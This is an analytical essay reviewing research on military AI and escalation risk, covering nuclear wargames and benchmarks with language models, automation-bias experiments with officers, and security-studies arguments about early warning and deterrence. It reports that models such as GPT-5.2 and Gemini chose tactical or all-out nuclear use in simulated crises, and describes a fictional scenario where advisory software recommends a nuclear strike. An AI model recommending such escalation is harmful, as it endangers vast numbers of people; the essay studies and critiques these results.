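| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0% | 75% |
| Median of its highest escalation level (maximum 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, according to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which the simulation's accident rule then raised to the maximum. Some of his footnotes instead describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war. The main text is more detailed and probably correct, but the discrepancy matters because it leaves some doubt about whether GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in those two cases or reached it by chance.

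The rules of Payne's simulation are the main reason to distrust the 95 per cent figure. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces and could trigger an accident, but the rules made a restrained player lose territory to an aggressive one. Payne treats GPT-5.2's defeats in games without a deadline as support for the theory that rivals exploit restraint, but his rules largely guaranteed that result. In some scenarios, a player was also told that its opportunity might not come again.

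Payne answers part of this objection. Each model played both sides under the same rules, and the models still behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show how often any model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

The deadline effect has a similar weakness. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. A player who is sure to lose when time runs out also risks nothing by gambling, so a last-minute nuclear strike is a sensible move in the game, though it would be terrible advice to a president. The result is still a useful warning for testers, because GPT-5.2 would have seemed restrained if tested only without a deadline, and real crises often involve ultimatums.

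Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the three he tested, which has since happened. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, analysts who want AI in wargames call for researchers to calibrate both the AI players and the games before anyone relies on the results. Payne similarly says simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

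### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions, including GPT-5.2, which Payne had also used. It was not meant to replicate Payne's games and had no opponent or score. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, which also works on military decision software. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers put every question to every model five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

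The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

A rate of 1.9 per cent may seem to contradict Payne's 95, but Jensen and colleagues counted answers while Payne counted games. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, so each involved about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

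1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45 per cent.

The rest of the difference could come from Payne's rules, from opponents provoking each other, or from the choice of models. The calculation also shows why a small error rate per answer should worry a commander who plans to consult a model throughout a crisis.

The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked the same question twice could therefore get different advice. Jensen and colleagues used a high temperature setting, which makes answers vary more. A lower setting would probably produce more agreement, but the answers could still be wrong.

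Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers say they cannot tell from their design whether this reflects a bias or a fair reading of North Korean strategy. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences that put the state's survival at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

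The questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures models' tendencies, not the quality of their advice. Multiple choice also leaves out most of what a good adviser does, such as asking for more information or proposing a telephone call. The benchmark is still a fairer test than Payne's of what a model might suggest to an official, because no rule rewards the model for escalating.

### Models against experts

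Researchers need people to compare a model with before they can decide whether it is too aggressive. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same wargame with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and with three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. In the game, an American aircraft carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they advised, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. The teams then had to plan what to do next.

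GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to human judgement. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, though all three models also had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire until attacked. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, possibly because the president ranked protecting American lives higher.

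The simulated teams were poor substitutes for real ones. Their members rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed the need for discussion. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions, so a planner could not have used these models to find out how a hawkish cabinet would react.

Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well its crew was trained. Neither had a significant effect on what the experts recommended. If that held in real life, it would undermine the American AI commission's hope that evidence about reliability would decide how far people depend on a system. But with about 24 teams in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 40 percentage points or more in how often teams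 chose an action, so accuracy may have influenced the experts without the experiment detecting it.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the players saw the crisis from an American point of view. Lamparth and colleagues claimed only that the models differed from the experts in ways that users could not easily foresee, not that the experts were right. They advised caution about replacing human recommendations with a model's.

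### People who take advice from AI

For officers who approve targets, the relevant experiments are those that measure whether a person accepts bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Australia, Sweden, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

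People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20 per cent of AI suggestions, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle group to overconfidence, because a little knowledge lets people think they understand a system before they have learned its limits. If they are right, a brief introductory course might leave soldiers more credulous about AI than no course would.

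However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, people identified an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one described as extensively tested. The sample also included very few AI experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

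Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people with university experience from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's suggestion against a picture guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

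Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets accepted its advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI. Cadets sometimes accepted wrong advice even though they had the means to check it.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, by the researchers' count. Distrust can also be deadly, and Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after their computer had correctly identified it. But the 45 per cent is probably too high, because the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers counted 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the 1,560 or so in which 702 people would have received AI advice on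 an easy picture. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of suggestions when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and after 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing tests. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. The matched public did not distinguish between the two descriptions of testing. The cadets' response supports the AI commission's idea of justified confidence better than the wargame with the misfiring weapon does. It also means a false assurance about testing would do more damage among trained officers than among civilians, because the officers act on it.

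The cadets' training may not explain why their results differed from the public's. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were all American, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues argue that the samples are comparable but accept that they have not proved what caused the difference. The task also lacked the fatigue and the pressure from a waiting commander that people face on a night shift in a targeting cell, and the experiment could not test whether people miss a threat because the software has failed to raise an alarm.

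### Wargames with autonomous weapons

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND researchers ran a wargame to explore how two armed forces with AI and autonomous systems react to each other, which experiments with pictures cannot show. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show how determined they were, which made the setting a kind of threat. The researchers thought that crewed systems might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

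A single game can show a plausible route to escalation, but not how likely it is. Its designers also have to decide in advance how the machines will behave. The same problem affects a second RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), which adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in battles between companies of soldiers. The game could help the researchers explore how commanders might use such vehicles, but the vehicles' accuracy was an assumption, because they wrote the rules and hit statistics themselves.

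RAND researchers recommended that planners evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems and operating concepts before using them in a conflict. This recommendation did not depend on how probable escalation was. Four years later the US strategy commission, which relied on RAND analysts, asked for new operational concepts that use AI but did not ask for that evaluation.

### What a commission could have concluded

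Commissioners can only use research that exists, and most of these experiments are recent.

| Body | Reported | Experiments published by then |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | March 2021 | RAND's two wargames |
| Australian reviewers | February 2023 | The same |
| Norwegian commission | May 2023 | The same |
| House of Lords committee | December 2023 | Also Horowitz and Kahn |
| US strategy commission | July 2024 | Also Rivera and colleagues, and an early version of Lamparth and colleagues |
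| Nagel defence commission | January 2025 | The same, with the full version of Lamparth and colleagues |
| British reviewers | June 2025 | The same |
| Nagel's AI committee | August 2025 | Also Elbaum and Panter |
| Swedish commission's final report | Due November 2026 | Also Payne, Kahn and colleagues, and Jensen and colleagues |

Until mid-2023, commissioners had no experimental basis for claiming that AI makes war more likely. They could have noted that machine speed had caused escalation in a wargame and asked their ministry to check each fast new system for the same danger. NSCAI wrote that autonomous weapons "potentially" risk escalation, which was about as much as the evidence supported. The Australian and Norwegian commissioners could have briefly made the same point.

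The Lords committee could draw on a survey that included a British sample. The survey supported the peers' wish to train operators, though a little knowledge may not be enough.

By July 2024, researchers had found that different language models behaved very differently in the same simulated crisis, and that their sudden escalations could not be predicted. With this stronger evidence, the American strategy commissioners could have recommended that no language model suggest military options to commanders until testers had run it through the same crisis many times, with different wording and under different pressures. Such trials need computers rather than a firing range, so they would hardly have delayed the adoption of drones.

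Commissions could not properly have concluded that AI is inclined to start nuclear wars. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, the most restrained models that Rivera and colleagues tested, launched no nuclear attacks. None of the simulations with language models tested software that recognises vehicles or predicts engine failures, so they gave no reason to slow the adoption of such software. From July 2025, a fair summary would also have had to mention that simple instructions can reduce escalation substantially.

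The British reviewers had most to learn from the experiment with aircraft pictures, because their targeting web would put suggestions in front of people who must decide quickly. They needed to know only that some people accept wrong advice they could have checked, not the exact percentages. They also needed to ask the ministry to measure how often its own officers do this with its own software, before the first version of the web entered service in 2026.

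## Arguments from security studies: why faster AI might raise or lower the risk of war

Experiments can show how an officer or a language model handles a single crisis, but the risk of war also depends on how rival governments respond to each other's weapons over many years. Security scholars have therefore mostly had to rely on theoretical arguments to judge whether faster AI makes war more likely. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) complained in *Algorithmic Stability* that claims about AI's dangers rested only on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. The same criticism applies to claims that AI keeps the peace, so the strength of the arguments on both sides depends on their premises.

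### Machines that react to each other

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argued that autonomous weapons could start a war that no leader had chosen. Altmann is a physicist, Sauer is a political scientist, and both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Their argument has five steps:

1. A weapon that waits for a person's approval reacts more slowly than one that decides for itself, so it tends to lose.
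2. Once one state lets its weapons decide, its rivals will probably do the same.
3. In a crisis, two swarms of drones may operate close together, and each must react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second.
4. Neither side can test beforehand how its software will interact with the enemy's.
5. A false sign of attack, such as sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a rocket flame, could therefore set off real shooting.

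Altmann and Sauer took their evidence for the fourth step from commerce. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until they had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. In the flash crash of May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped make American share prices fall sharply until circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can suspend a battle between two states the way an exchange can suspend trading among people who are bound by its rules.

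The second step also has some support. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary and later vice chair of the American AI commission, said the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more to machines. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, has suggested that the side with the better algorithms may win a fight between swarms, even if the other side has better drones. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that warfare would probably shift to swarms over the next several decades.

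The third step is weaker. Altmann and Sauer expect many swarms to consist of cheap, disposable drones, and a government has little reason to start a war over losing some of them. The pressure to shoot first is strong only when the swarm protects something valuable, such as an aircraft carrier. Commanders also have reasons to keep control. Altmann and Sauer accept that armed forces fear weapons that could destroy friendly units faster than anyone could intervene. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that leaders usually avoid limiting their own choices because they want to decide when a conflict escalates. A navy could program its drones to retreat until a person allowed them to fire, which would also act as a circuit breaker. Horowitz, who also worked on the experiments with aircraft pictures, was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024.

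Altmann and Sauer also worried about deliberate attacks. Swarms cost little, are hard to defend against and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, which could tempt a government to strike first. The evidence is thin. According to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), research suggests that uncrewed weapons might influence leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but the size of the effect is unclear.

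### Nuclear missiles that are easier to find

Nuclear deterrence relies on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Russia and China protect that ability partly by keeping some missiles on mobile launchers and hiding others in submarines. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 for specialists in nuclear weapons and AI. Some of the specialists feared that AI would help an enemy combine data from many sensors and track the mobile launchers. A government that expected to lose its missiles might build more or fire first in a crisis.

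The tracking software could be dangerous even if it didn't work, as long as the missiles' owner believed it did. Geist and Lohn thought a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. They interpreted Russia's development of a nuclear-armed underwater drone and its return to large missiles in fixed silos as responses to fear of American sensors and precision weapons. The silo missiles in particular would tempt Russian leaders to launch before American warheads arrived.

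RAND's own model suggested that an attack on mobile launchers would be difficult. Even if an attacker knew a launcher's exact position, it would need about three large submarine-launched warheads with a ten-minute flight to cover the area the launcher could reach in that time. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. Geist and Lohn therefore proposed verifiable agreements not to base these missiles near mobile launchers. Norway's refusal to host permanent foreign bases in peacetime follows a similar logic.

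The size of the arsenal matters too. Suppose AI let an attacker destroy each launcher with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 launchers of a large power would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent,

and on average five would survive. Against a state with only ten launchers, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent. A capability aimed at a small nuclear power could therefore threaten it badly without coming close to disarming Russia. But Geist and Lohn noted that Russia and China still object to American efforts of this kind, because the technology might later mature into a threat to them.

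Horowitz doubts that AI will make either kind of missile easy to destroy. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass on the positions and strike before the launchers moved. Small uncrewed underwater vehicles have too little power and too poor a radio link to follow submarines reliably. AI researchers at the RAND workshops also thought the missiles' owner could deceive recognition software. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces use AI for deception, which suggests that hiding will still be possible. An attacker therefore has good reason to hesitate, but this may not reassure the owner, whose fear is the source of the danger that Geist and Lohn described.

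### Networks that serve nuclear and conventional forces

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, worries more about misunderstanding. His *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) starts from the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to defend itself can make others feel less safe. Armed forces that depend on digital data have a further problem, because each side can gain by attacking the other's data first.

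In many states, nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, radars and communications. An American cyberattack meant to blind China's conventional missiles might also damage the network that warns of a nuclear attack. Chinese leaders could then conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. AI could make such inadvertent escalation more likely by finding weaknesses in networks faster and leaving less time to explain the mistake.

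Someone outside the dispute could also cause the misunderstanding. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a false news report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. AI now makes it much easier to fake a video of generals planning an attack. The main counterargument is that governments can correct false reports before they lead to a crisis. In 2016, Israel's defence ministry denied the report and no crisis followed. Fakes are most dangerous when two governments already expect an attack and have no trusted way to contact each other.

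Johnson's remedy is to keep nuclear weapons and their networks separate from conventional ones. Separate networks would cost more, and the American strategy commissioners of 2024 leaned away from separation because they wanted concepts that consider how nuclear and conventional forces work together.

### Competition and the temptation to skip tests

All these dangers grow if armed forces use AI before they have tested it. Johnson's *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) illustrates this with a fictional crisis over Taiwan. China and the United States both rush advisory software into service before testing is complete, though people still authorise every step. At 6.30 a.m. a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese uncrewed vessel. The American software recommends a show of force. The Chinese software interprets this as a sign of an attack and recommends striking first. By 7.55 the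 American software is recommending a limited nuclear strike.

The story illustrates that human authorisation alone may not prevent a disaster. But the disaster happens only because leaders accept each recommendation within minutes and nobody phones the other side. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians would not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine or blindly follow its advice.

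Several authors explain why governments might neglect testing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race to build artificial general intelligence would make reducing risk a lower priority and leave less time to calm crises or negotiate agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that states with less time to decide could delegate nuclear launches to AI, and questions whether recent assurances rule this out for every nuclear power. Scharre describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a competition over who adopts AI best, since AI takes only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. In such a competition, testing is more likely to be cut, because cutting it speeds up adoption without extra spending.

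Horowitz thinks the danger depends on timing. People often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later learn what it can do. He expects the most danger when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. Very slow progress would be safer because officers would judge the system unready. Very fast progress might also be safer because the faults would disappear sooner.

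His main reply to the argument about competition is that armed forces want their weapons to work. He notes that a key obstacle to adopting AI in the American military has been the fear that it can't be validated in critical systems. This is less reassuring now that Hegseth has cut the test office and set a 30-day deadline for new models. Wanting reliable weapons also doesn't help when officers wrongly believe a system already works.

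Horowitz expects states to take the greatest risks when they doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. North Korea or Pakistan might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States. He also suggests that authoritarian rulers might prefer machines to officers who could disobey them. AI Frontiers argues the opposite, because such rulers dislike giving power to anyone or anything. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is some evidence of restraint, although China would be unlikely to publicise a secret project of that kind.

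### How far to trust a warning

AI may have its best chance of preventing a war by improving early warning. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and decide on a response, but hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre around sensors can cut this to less than ten. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a launch sooner could restore some of that time. For example, if leaders have eight minutes and analysts need four of them to assess the data, software that does the work in one minute would leave the leaders seven minutes to think instead of four.

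Speed helps only if the leaders know how much to trust the alarm. Suppose that on any given occasion the true probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, that the software detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. In a million such occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the software would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 cases. The probability that an alarm is real is

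99 / (99 + 999.9) ≈ 9 per cent.

More than nine in ten alarms would be false, even though the software is right more than 99.8 per cent of the time. The estimated probability of attack, 1 in 10,000, is also rather high, because with one assessment a day it would mean an attack every 27 years on average. If the probability were lower, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real.

Now suppose a second system with the same error rates, but with entirely different sensors, has to confirm the alarm. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks, and of the 1,000 false alarms it would confirm only about one. The probability then becomes

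98.01 / (98.01 + 1.00) ≈ 99 per cent.

Requiring both systems to agree has a price, since together they miss two attacks in 100 instead of one.

| Change to the example | Probability that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Software detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 0.1% to 0.01% | 50% |
| Independent second system confirms | 99% |
| Second system confirms, but repeats one in ten of the false alarms | 50% |
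| Leaders put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, with one system | 91% |

A warning system therefore improves much more by raising fewer false alarms than by detecting more attacks. Testers can measure the false-alarm rate because armed forces have decades of records from days without a nuclear attack. They cannot measure the detection rate the same way because, as Horowitz notes, developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks.

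A second warning system is useful only if it is independent of the first. Two programs that analyse the same satellite images may both mistake sunlight for a missile, and NSCAI's proposal to check one sensor against others would help only if the sensors fail for different reasons. An enemy could also try to deceive both systems. Geist and Lohn warned that an attacker might find a pattern of launches that software would classify as harmless, and that this would make striking first more attractive.

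Leaders in a crisis naturally think an attack is more likely, and the last row of the table shows the effect. If they are right, they should take the alarm seriously. But if fear has led them to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will treat an alarm that has a 9 per cent chance of being real as if it had a 91 per cent chance. Better software cannot correct that mistake. Altmann and Sauer recount that both superpowers received false warnings during the Cold War, including one from training tapes that someone had mistakenly loaded into a live system, and that each time people checked and found the error.

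### Deterrence and the cost of delay

The commissions argue for faster AI adoption on the grounds that stronger forces deter attack. This assumes that AI strengthens the defender, that a rival would attack a weaker defender, and that the rival can tell how strong the defender is. The last assumption is doubtful because, as AI Frontiers points out, intelligence officers can count ships and tanks but can't easily estimate how well an enemy's software would perform in battle. Rivals may therefore be undeterred by an effective targeting network that is kept secret, or frightened by a mediocre one that a government advertises well.

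Geist and Lohn describe a more hopeful kind of deterrence. If AI made it hard to prepare an attack in secret, allies would need less reassurance and nuclear powers could keep fewer weapons, which would make their rivals feel safer. But they set demanding conditions. Both sides would need similar intelligence and peaceful intentions, and officials would need good grounds for trusting the system.

Automation might also strengthen deterrence by making threats harder to withdraw. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because people have less control over them. That lack of control also makes an accident more dangerous.

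Delay in adopting new technology can be harmful. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and kept their soldiers on older muzzle-loaders, which probably weakened their army. Similarly, if officers ignore warning software that has become better than they are at spotting false alarms, they will make mistakes it could have prevented. People also err when stressed, tired or angry, so software that is merely steadier could save lives.

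How much a country loses by falling behind depends on how far behind it is. AI Frontiers compares AI with older arms races. Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17, yet Germany still fought the British fleet to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Leaders talk about AI as though second place meant defeat, and that belief makes the race more dangerous than a modest gap would. If a lead in AI really were decisive, however, the country behind would have good reason to worry.

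That worry could itself lead to war. Zachary Burdette and three colleagues examined six ways AI might lead to war, according to RAND. One is a preventive attack by a state that fears its rival is about to gain a large advantage, and another is aggression by a state that already has one. They consider a major war unlikely because nuclear deterrence, human oversight and crisis-management procedures still restrain leaders. This is a reasonable forecast for the near future, but it assumes that these safeguards will hold, and Geist and Lohn, Johnson, and Altmann and Sauer expect AI to weaken some of them.

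### Why better predictions leave more to judge

Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech disagree with the many arguments about speed that treat AI as a replacement for people who decide slowly. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier. For example, software can estimate the chance of rain from past weather, but someone still has to judge whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella, according to The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*. As prediction becomes easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable.

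Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that armies at war may lack the plentiful data and fairly clear aims that companies such as Amazon have. They therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy. They conclude that the human element will matter more as armed forces rely more on AI.

In the earlier calculation about Israel striking on a warning, AI might estimate the probability of an attack, but leaders have to decide how much worse it is to miss an attack than to strike unnecessarily. A faster estimate therefore means that leaders face the difficult part of the decision sooner.

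The best reply to the claim that judgement will stay with people is that newer AI does more than predict. Language models propose plans and weigh aims against each other, so they can supply something that resembles judgement, and their users may not notice that they have handed it over. The simulated crises suggest that different models would make very different choices about how much risk to take, which strengthens the case for leaving judgement to people.

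If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that judgement is scarce, a commission should recommend that a ministry buying targeting software also increase its number of experienced officers. Georgia Tech reports that many policymakers instead assume that automated systems could replace soldiers.

### Who sits on a commission, and what it leaves to others

Scholars disagree enough that commissioners can largely choose which arguments to believe, so the commissioners' backgrounds matter. Ties to companies that sell AI are a concern, but overconfidence may be a bigger one. Horowitz cites business research in which overconfident chief executives were more likely to pursue technological innovation, and so more likely to back something that fails. That research concerns companies, but it is a good reason to give a commission at least one member who has spent a career finding faults in weapons.

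A commission's mandate can also bias its conclusions. Governments usually ask what a rival might do and seldom ask how the rival will interpret the response, which is the central question in the security dilemma. In 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts who advised President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon threaten American bombers on their bases. The press obtained its findings, which fed the popular belief in a "missile gap". The gap did not exist, and AI Frontiers counts it among the exaggerations that contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

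Because the work is divided between bodies, all of them can miss the danger that Geist and Lohn described, even if each does its own work well. A strategy commission may recommend better sensors for finding submarines and leave nuclear questions to a separate panel, which may regard the sensors as ordinary naval equipment. A test office will check whether the sensors find submarines, but not whether they alarm the country that owns them.

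There is nevertheless a good case for dividing the work. Few people understand both nuclear strategy and the statistics of recognition software, and a commission with four months cannot learn either. The fullest accounts of how military AI fails came from specialist bodies, a commission in the United States and a committee in Britain. Separate safety bodies are also harder to pressure than an office like the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which had to promote AI as well as check it. A commission that decides everything together might give up a testing rule to get unanimous support for a budget.

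If governments excluded everyone with ties to industry from review commissions, they would lose many of the people who understand the technology, so disclosure and a more varied witness list are better remedies. As for the commissions' mandates, armed forces exist to deal with adversaries, and foreign ministries already employ diplomats to work out how those adversaries think.

But the division works only if one body passes its questions to the next. Strategy commissioners who want better sensors can recommend that, before signing the contract, the ministry ask the nuclear panel how Russia or China would react, instead of working this out themselves.
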